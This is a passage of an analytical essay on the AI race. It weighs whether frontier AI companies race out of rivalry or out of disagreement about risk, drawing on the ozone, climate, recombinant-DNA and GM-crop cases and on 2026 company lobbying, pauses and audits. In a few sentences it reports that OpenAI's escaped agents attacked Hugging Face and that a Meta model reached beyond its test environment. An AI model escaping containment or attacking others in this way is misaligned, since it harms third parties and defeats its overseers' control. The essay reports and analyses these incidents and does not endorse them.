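*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes Anthropic making almost exactly this argument. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic reasons, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others, a choice it calls "a calculated bet". Tan cites similar reasoning from Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and from Altman, who has described AI led by democratic America as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

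Tan attributes all three to a belief in one's own superior safety, which seems too simple. Altman's argument is mainly about who would control a working AI, and Amodei has made that argument too. In September 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands AI to authoritarian powers. In the model, fear of a rival's victory makes losing worse, while the saviour premium comes only from a difference in the risk of ruin. Better safety practices at a rival company would address the concern about ruin but not the fear of that rival winning.

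The argument is also convenient for those who make it. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that some people dismiss executives' warnings as attempts to look like the technology's best stewards, and Frazier points to Amodei's large financial stake. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it more cautious, but later left, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Anthropic may still be safer than its rivals, but that isn't enough to justify the bet, because a safer company can still make the world more dangerous if its presence hurries the others.

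The saviour argument can also worsen the curse by adding developers. Distrust of Google helped create OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped create Anthropic and xAI. If each of these companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly taking some disastrous step, going from one company to four would raise the total chance from 10 to 34 per cent. A very careful newcomer adds less risk, but it lowers the total only if it makes the others more careful or displaces one of them.

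Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much the company's restraint depends on its rivals. Anthropic had earlier committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It now says that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and that it cannot promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if others do not. GovAI thinks that, on balance, admitting such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice.

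The policy does commit Anthropic to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay them until it can make a strong case for their safety or no longer believes the lead is significant. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the catastrophic risk, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. The saviour premium is small or absent in both situations, because either no rival is close or the close rivals are safe. Neither commitment covers the situation where the premium is largest, when a close rival has weak protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has not promised to.

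## Ozone, climate, genetic engineering and the link between agreement and action

In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases also used in refrigerators and air conditioners, because officials suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The government acted while many people still disputed the evidence. It also had no promise that other countries would follow, whereas much of Anthropic's restraint depends on what its rivals do.

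### Ozone before and after 1987

The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed in 1974 that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. By an earlier estimate, losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. As Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, an executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a US Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and many Europeans agreed. Even without proof, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, since giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice.

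In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. A review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization the next year concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses elsewhere too. But when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic hole, and the panel that confirmed CFCs as the main cause did not report until 1988. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no part in the talks because its cause was unsettled, though Sunstein thinks it mattered because it caught the public's imagination. The signatories therefore agreed to halve CFCs by 1998 while some still doubted the harm. That figure was a compromise between the 95 per cent cut the United States wanted and the freeze the European Community preferred.

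The United States pushed for the larger cut because it expected to gain enormously. Its Environmental Protection Agency compared three options, counting only costs and benefits to Americans, in 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | All countries act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
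| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

If the United States had controlled CFCs alone, the benefits would have been about 65 times the cost, so the decision would have been right even if the EPA had greatly overestimated them. Most of the value came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA expected to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs. On these estimates, the United States did better by controlling CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock. But its efforts alone would have reduced ozone loss by 2100 only from 50 to 49 per cent, so it had good reason to act first and then press all other countries to join.

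The costs fell mainly on a few chemical companies, some of which found they could profit from the change. After the 1978 ban, American producers had less to lose from further limits. DuPont endorsed an international freeze in 1986, when it was making progress with safe substitutes and a worldwide agreement would create a market for them. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was a large exporter of CFCs, and the British government, which listened to it closely, led the opposition. ICI changed its position once it saw that it could make money from substitutes. Its commercial prospects may have influenced its view of the science, though the evidence was also improving in those years.

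#### How trade brought in the other countries

The EPA's figures explain American enthusiasm for the Montreal Protocol better than they explain why almost every other country joined. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Scott Barrett (2008) gives much of the credit to the treaty's design and thinks protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have expanded its CFC industry and sold to countries that had closed theirs. The treaty therefore banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, so staying out became less attractive as membership grew. The threat was credible because the ban would also help members by stopping production from moving abroad, and members never had to carry it out. Poorer countries had ten extra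 years before their cuts began, and from 1990 richer countries agreed to pay poorer countries' costs of complying. By July 2007 the richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

Trade threats do not always work this well. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a shared good produces at best a coordination game like the stag hunt. In the paper's laboratory experiment, the link helped or hurt depending on how much players could gain from trade compared with the shared good.

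Sunstein reported in 2007 that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent, and every country eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to a 2022 international scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites an estimate that the protocol had already cut greenhouse emissions by four times as much as the main climate treaty of the time aimed to.

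### Climate change and the limits of agreement

In 1992, more than 180 countries signed a convention that aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to bring their combined emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, but it set no limits for developing countries.

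Sunstein compares the Kyoto Protocol's costs and benefits, as he did for ozone, using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Even if every country complied, the treaty would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. The benefits would be small because the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The Senate, which had backed strong action on ozone by 80 votes to 2, voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new limits.

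If these estimates are right, the United States preferred no treaty to this one even with everyone complying, so better enforcement would not have brought it in. The estimates don't show that it would refuse every treaty. Sunstein thinks a well-designed agreement would be in the world's interest, and notes that other economists put the damage from warming much higher. Daniel Magraw replies that Sunstein's comparison plays down large differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis.

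Countries that did ratify Kyoto often gave up little or failed to comply. Russia received a limit equal to its 1990 emissions when its emissions were already 30 per cent below that level. Canada accepted a real cut, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. Barrett explains that the penalty for exceeding a limit was ineffective. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a generous new limit before agreeing to that period, or miss the target again.

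In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20 per cent by 2005, but by 2004 they had risen by 32 per cent. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that total greenhouse emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before. To keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as the UN now thinks possible, emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Countries' latest pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) reports that the UN expects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries meet those pledges and keep up similar efforts, and 2.8°C under current policies.

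Agreement about the harm from climate change is broad but incomplete. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) notes that President Trump has called climate change a hoax and that the United States has formally left the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets. But emissions stayed high for decades under governments that accepted the science, so denial can't fully explain the failure to cut them.

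#### Free-riding or conflict at home

The usual explanation is free-riding. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in one country. That country gains from any cut that costs it less than $10 a tonne, whatever other countries do. It has no selfish reason to make cuts that cost between $10 and $100 a tonne, although the world would be better off if it did. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg individually promised to meet the Toronto target, and all four failed, which Barrett blames on free-riding.

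A few large countries could not easily solve climate change on their own. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, put China's share of net emissions at 23 per cent and the United States' at 12 per cent. Even if the two worked together, about two-thirds of emissions would be outside their control.

One weakness of this account is that it treats a country as a single actor with a single sum of costs and benefits. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects to Sunstein's figures on this ground, arguing that national totals are a poor guide to what politicians will do. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, go further, finding that the evidence for free-riding is weak compared with the theory's influence. They argue that governments adopt climate policies whether or not other countries do, and with or without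 a treaty to restrain free-riders. In their view, climate policy depends mainly on the struggle within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

The Senate's 1997 vote fits both accounts. A country afraid of free-riders would object to a treaty that left out China and India. But Robert Byrd, one of the resolution's two main sponsors, represented the coal-mining state of West Virginia, and the same objection was a publicly acceptable way to protect the coal industry.

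Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that Aklin and Mildenberger tested the wrong predictions. The standard theory does not imply that countries will match each other's policies, or that they will do nothing without a treaty. In the $10 example, the country makes every cut that costs less than $10, without a treaty and regardless of what others do, and it is still free-riding on everyone else. Evidence that governments act alone therefore cannot refute the theory.

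This seems right, but supporters of the theory then need other evidence that governments hold back because the benefits go abroad. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) complain that such evidence is missing in the title of their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, one attempt to supply it, compares pledges under the Paris Agreement and finds that other countries together pledged cuts 2.5 to 10.8 times as large as the American ones. This doesn't prove that nobody is free-riding on the United States. If the US share of emissions is 12 per cent, the rest of the world emits about seven times as much, so a ratio of seven would mean only that others had pledged to do as much in proportion. The comparison also covers only pledges, which cost governments nothing until they carry them out.

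Conditional offers to act have a poor record. At Kyoto, the European Union offered a 15 per cent cut if other rich countries matched it, but eventually accepted 8 per cent. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries and found that a foreign government's pledge increased public support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. The pause that Hassabis and Amodei say they would prefer is also conditional, although an unconditional pledge may sway their rivals less than it sways the public.

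Free-riding and conflict at home can occur together. In the example, free-riding makes a government ignore the $90 of damage that falls on other countries, and a powerful coal industry may also make it count the $10 at home as $2. A treaty that solved the free-rider problem would do little to change the behavior of a government that wanted little restraint anyway. By the definitions used here, that government fits the disagreement explanation, because those with the most influence over it think the cost of restraint outweighs the harm, even if they accept everything scientists say about the climate.

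### Recombinant DNA and a pause based on a guess

Biologists once held back from research on much weaker evidence of harm than governments had about the climate. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

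In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger that worried them. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

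The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg feared that provisional rules would become law. The majority agreed to match precautions to their best guess at the danger. Most experiments could resume, but the riskier ones required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few were still not allowed. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated, and no one is known to have fallen ill because of the technique.

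The pause affected the researchers themselves, delaying most of them by a few months. Uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation in the laboratory games, but the biologists lost so little by waiting that an unproven danger was reason enough to pause. They did not need to agree on how likely the harm was, only that nobody knew and that they could soon find out more.

Scientists also had little to gain by breaking the moratorium, because they earn credit for experiments by publishing them, and publishing would have revealed the violation. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, so their funders could punish them. Many scientists also preferred to write their own rules before politicians imposed some. Their concern about political intervention was reasonable, since in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT for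 several months.

Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can pause experiments than that the pause prevented a disaster, because they may have been safe all along. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

### Genetically modified crops and two sets of rules

The same technique led to a dispute that has lasted for decades. American farmers began planting genetically modified crops widely in 1996. The United States regulated these crops much like others, judging the product rather than how it was made, while the European Union wrote special rules for anything involving genetic modification. Public trust in European food regulators was also low, because in 1996 the British government, after years of saying beef was safe, acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it.

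The first genetically modified crops resisted insects or weedkillers. Farmers and seed companies gained from them, but shoppers saw little benefit, so they had little reason to accept even a remote risk. Some critics worried about allergies, while others worried about wild plants or the power of seed companies, concerns that no food-safety test could address. In 1998 the EU stopped approving new modified crops. American officials estimated that this cost their farmers about $300 million a year in lost maize sales.

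In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's treatment of genetically modified products. A panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had applied an undeclared moratorium on approvals from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay, including in 24 of the 27 applications at issue. It found that nine bans in six member countries lacked an adequate risk assessment, since the EU's own scientific committees had already judged the products acceptable. The panel did not decide whether genetically modified foods are safe in general.

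The complaining countries won the case without changing many minds. The EU had resumed approvals in 2004, but in 2015 it allowed its members to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so. In 2019 American farmers planted about 71.5 million hectares of genetically modified crops, while farmers in the EU planted about 112,000, nearly all in Spain.

Official scientific reviews in Europe and the United States differed much less than the policies did. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 EU-funded research projects and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2016. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 88 per cent of scientists in a large American association thought modified foods were safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults.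 The gap in policy therefore probably stems more from trust, early rules and the influence of farmers than from what scientists on each side believed.

Members of the ozone treaty threatened trade restrictions against countries that would not limit ozone-depleting chemicals. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, exporters instead used trade law to challenge the EU's restrictions. The ruling could require the EU to follow its own procedures and justify its bans, but it could not make Europeans want the crops.

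### Agreement and action compared with AI

| Case | Agreement on the harm | Who bore the cost of restraint | What was agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Strong but incomplete in 1987 | Chemical companies, some of which could sell substitutes | Binding cuts, with trade measures against outsiders | Emissions down more than 95% by 2007 |
| Climate | Broad among governments since 1992 | Fossil-fuel companies, their workers and energy users | Targets with weak penalties or none | 58.4 billion tonnes emitted in 2025 |
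| Recombinant DNA | Little, since the danger was conjectural | Researchers, mostly through a short delay | A voluntary pause, then graded precautions | About seven months' pause and no known illness |
| Modified crops | Lasting dispute between governments | Farmers and seed companies | No joint restraint; the EU acted alone | 71.5 million hectares in the United States and 0.1 million in the EU in 2019 |

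In the ozone and DNA cases, people adopted restraints without fully agreeing on the harm, while in the climate case broad agreement was not enough to produce restraint. Whether people acted was more closely tied to how difficult restraint was than to how much they agreed, although four cases chosen because they are famous cannot prove a general rule.

AI companies have no obvious substitute, like the ones DuPont had for CFCs, that would let them earn similar profits without the danger. A state that held back its AI development alone would also gain much less than the United States did by cutting CFCs if another state's AI could still cause a catastrophe.

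Climate change involves nearly every country and most of the world's economy, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. That should make an AI agreement easier to negotiate. But the prospect of a lasting advantage from being first drives the AI race, and no country gains such an advantage by emitting carbon dioxide first. Climate damage also accumulates over decades, so governments have time to correct mistakes, while the loss of control over an AI system might be sudden and permanent.

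A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium could benefit only by publishing the results, but an AI company can secretly use a model to write software or speed up its own research. Its investors also expect profits, and it could lose its lead during a seven-month pause.

Europe could disagree with the United States about modified crops and still get most of the protection it wanted, because a ban on planting works largely within a country's own borders. National rules can also protect against some harms from AI, such as biased hiring systems. But a country that banned advanced AI at home would still be exposed to a catastrophe that began abroad.

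## Testing the two explanations against the conduct of AI companies and governments

In the earlier mixed pair, the developer who put the risk at 1 per cent and the one who put it at 20 per cent both ended up building. Both would hire engineers, buy chips and release models as fast as they could, so an outsider who watches only their speed can't tell which one doubts the danger and which one believes in it but builds because of competition.

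In the discussion under Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), Barnett suggested looking at what AI companies lobby for. He argued that companies race because they value economic growth differently and expect the danger to rise at different rates, which made the cause "epistemic, not game-theoretic". He predicted that if companies wanted joint restraint, they would support measures that slowed everyone and go as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no company lobbying for slower progress internationally.

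### Four tests

Barnett's test is whether a company seeks rules that bind everyone. One can also ask whether it takes on burdens that its rivals don't, whether it accepts outside checks, and whether it would slow down if it had no rivals. The table shows the answers to expect from three kinds of company.

| | Worried but trapped by rivals | Not worried | Using talk of danger to hamper rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
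| Seeks rules that bind everyone | Yes | No | Yes, if they cost rivals more |
| Bears costs alone | Seldom, and mostly small ones | Only when caution is good business | Only for show |
| Accepts outside checks | Yes, especially if rivals do | Only harmless ones | Yes, if it can choose the checker |
| Would slow down without rivals | Yes | No | No |

The last test would show which explanation is right, but nobody can remove a company's rivals to see what it does. The other tests provide weaker evidence if a company that isn't worried about AI risks would often behave the same way.

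Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be worried about AI risks or not. A worried company would ask for binding rules 80 per cent of the time, and an unworried one 40 per cent, perhaps to please voters. If the company asks for them, the chance that it is worried rises to 67 per cent. Suppose it then also makes a large sacrifice that its rivals don't, which a worried company would do 30 per cent of the time and an unworried one 5 per cent. The chance rises to 92 per cent. If it makes no such sacrifice, the chance falls only to 60 per cent, because competition would keep most worried companies racing too. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two acts are independent evidence, although a single publicity campaign could produce both.

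### What the companies asked lawmakers for

Barnett's description was fair in 2025. That June, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. But the national standard he wanted instead would have required companies to publish their plans for testing models and reducing risks, which a company can do without slowing down. In July 2026, Hassabis asked for a standards body within the US government to evaluate frontier models. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares complained that there was no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous.

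The requests grew stronger in September. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills on the 9th. Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, first by coordinating within democracies and eventually through agreements with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

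Amodei said that when people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. If this account is right, he had held back partly because he doubted a slowdown would do any good, and not only because of competition. New evidence then changed his mind, even though he had no new way to bind his rivals.

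On 30 November he went further. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models and to make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, but left the laboratories to agree on the standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. A company that resists limits only because it fears others will cheat should care a lot about both, so Anthropic's proposal fits the trap better than OpenAI's.

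Within the United States, Barnett's prediction for trapped companies has largely come true. Internationally, the evidence is mixed. Amodei wants an agreement with China, but he and OpenAI also support three bills that would tighten American controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The bills would slow Chinese developers but not American ones, so a company that cared only about winning would support them too. Amodei has another reason. He thinks American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead China, so a longer lead would allow more caution, though Chinese leaders may well see little difference between that motive and wanting to win.

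#### Lobbying that points the other way

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that in September he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may simply prefer one national law to many state laws, but leaders desperate for rules that slowed everyone would probably accept an audit law wherever they could get one.

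Anthropic has a similar problem. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, because the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was imprecise and would be rewritten. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The critics may have changed his mind, or the private draft may show what Anthropic would settle for. The position the company takes on a bill's final text when Congress votes will be better evidence than either document.

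### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how the strategy would work. Audits cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on audits, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half.

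Malone News describes how the big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they persuaded it to keep paying for the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the new requirements too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears something similar in AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he objects that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the standards and the speed limit for everyone.

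Part of the charge has already been tested. Townhall pointed out that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. In November Amodei wrote that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued. That is an unlikely position for a company seeking protection, although defending existing law adds no new costs for Anthropic. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), his proposals would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups. Companies just behind the leaders have more reason to complain, because limiting every company's pace of development would tend to keep them behind.

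Even if the charge is true, it does not show that Anthropic disbelieves its own warnings. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, Baptists on principle and bootleggers because the bans closed the legal competition. A company can have both motives. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, takes roughly this view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise any that hindered the company.

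### Costs that the companies bore alone

On the night Amodei published his September essay, Sacks told him and Altman to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, had claimed that their lead was growing, and needed nobody's permission. He said that if they didn't slow down, he would conclude that they were seeking regulatory capture or trying to influence the election.

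His conclusion does not follow in general, since a trapped company would also keep going. It is more plausible if the two companies were far ahead, because a company with a long lead can slow down without losing it. But they may not have been far ahead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents.

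One company's restraint has failed to slow the others before. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot but held it back for further safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

#### OpenAI's pauses

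OpenAI has accepted delays and extra computing since its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. In September it paused training of its most advanced models, and on the 28th it held back a finished one, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Altman also put off selling shares to the public in 2026, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do.

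Sacks thinks most of this is simply good business. A company whose models attack third parties may face lawsuits, and customers want products that behave predictably. He has a point, because even an executive who thought the risk of human extinction was absurd would stop training after an incident like the one in July. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI worries about models that hack other companies, but weaker evidence that it worries about catastrophe.

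#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had caused the delay, so Sacks's explanation fits less well here. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

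Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. One purpose of the delay was to protect the model from theft, which any owner would want. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

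The delay also looks smaller given METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. At that speed, a year produces as much progress as 24 months did before. If all research had stopped for six weeks, the year would still have produced about 21 months' worth, and smaller-scale research in fact continued.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much, though a change in stock indexes also forced some funds to buy the shares that day. The company had raised $81 billion by listing on the stock market earlier in the month. Karpf takes the listing as a sign that commercial ambition comes before safety, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone it. But a worried company that felt unable to stop would also need money to keep up, so the listing is weak evidence of what Amodei believes. It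 may have more effect on what he can do later, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who expect it to grow.

### Outside checks

On 29 September, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on behalf of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but the accord created no legal requirements. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. A company that thought the danger was imaginary could sign such an accord to please the president, so the signatures barely help to distinguish between the two explanations.

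Letting evaluators work inside the company is a stronger commitment, which Anthropic made in the September essay and Altman made for OpenAI. How much it reveals depends on whether the company can choose the evaluators, stop them from publishing or send them away. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that such auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies published firm commitments. Karpf adds that supervisors inside banks have power because the government puts them there. He expects poorly paid evaluators sitting beside highly paid engineers to apply for the engineers' jobs.

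Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties are a good reason to have someone other than the company choose its evaluators. But they did not stop METR from publicly faulting Anthropic's August risk report shortly before the company sold its shares.

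Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would take away Anthropic's power to dismiss them. OpenAI has started to publish its models' scores for perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though rivals could learn from the scores. But Diario TI reports that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

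Hassabis welcomed the September essay, but he no longer ran Google's model development. Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff in April to move faster, as Anthropic pulled ahead with its Mythos model. In August Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who already led Gemini, took over as its head. Hassabis may sincerely want a slowdown while the people who set Google's pace do not.

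They may also see less danger. Schock (2026) reports in *Deepmind* that Kavukcuoglu said in November that Google was still some way from recursive self-improvement, although AI agents already plan and run some of its experiments. Another Google executive, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of it. If Kavukcuoglu's view prevails inside Google, disagreement about the danger explains part of the company's conduct.

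Google also delayed a flagship Gemini model by two months in 2026, longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. It did so because the model lagged behind rivals at tasks such as coding, so a delay alone is poor evidence of caution.

Meta and xAI are harder to judge. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, and he and Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord, but neither act required much of their companies. Musk also had a commercial link to Anthropic, which leased a large computing centre from his company SpaceX in May, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #167*. Meta has disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, so it had some of the same reasons for caution as OpenAI. The press instead contrasted the two companies, most bluntly in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The conduct of Meta and xAI is especially uninformative because both are trying to catch up,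 and slowing down alone would put them further behind whatever they believed.

In September, Berkowitz saw no comparable change of view in China. Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are at most six to 12 months behind the best American ones, so Chinese developers are also trying to catch up. A freeze would keep them behind, and they could oppose it for that reason even if they feared AI as much as Amodei does.

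### Whether they would slow down without rivals

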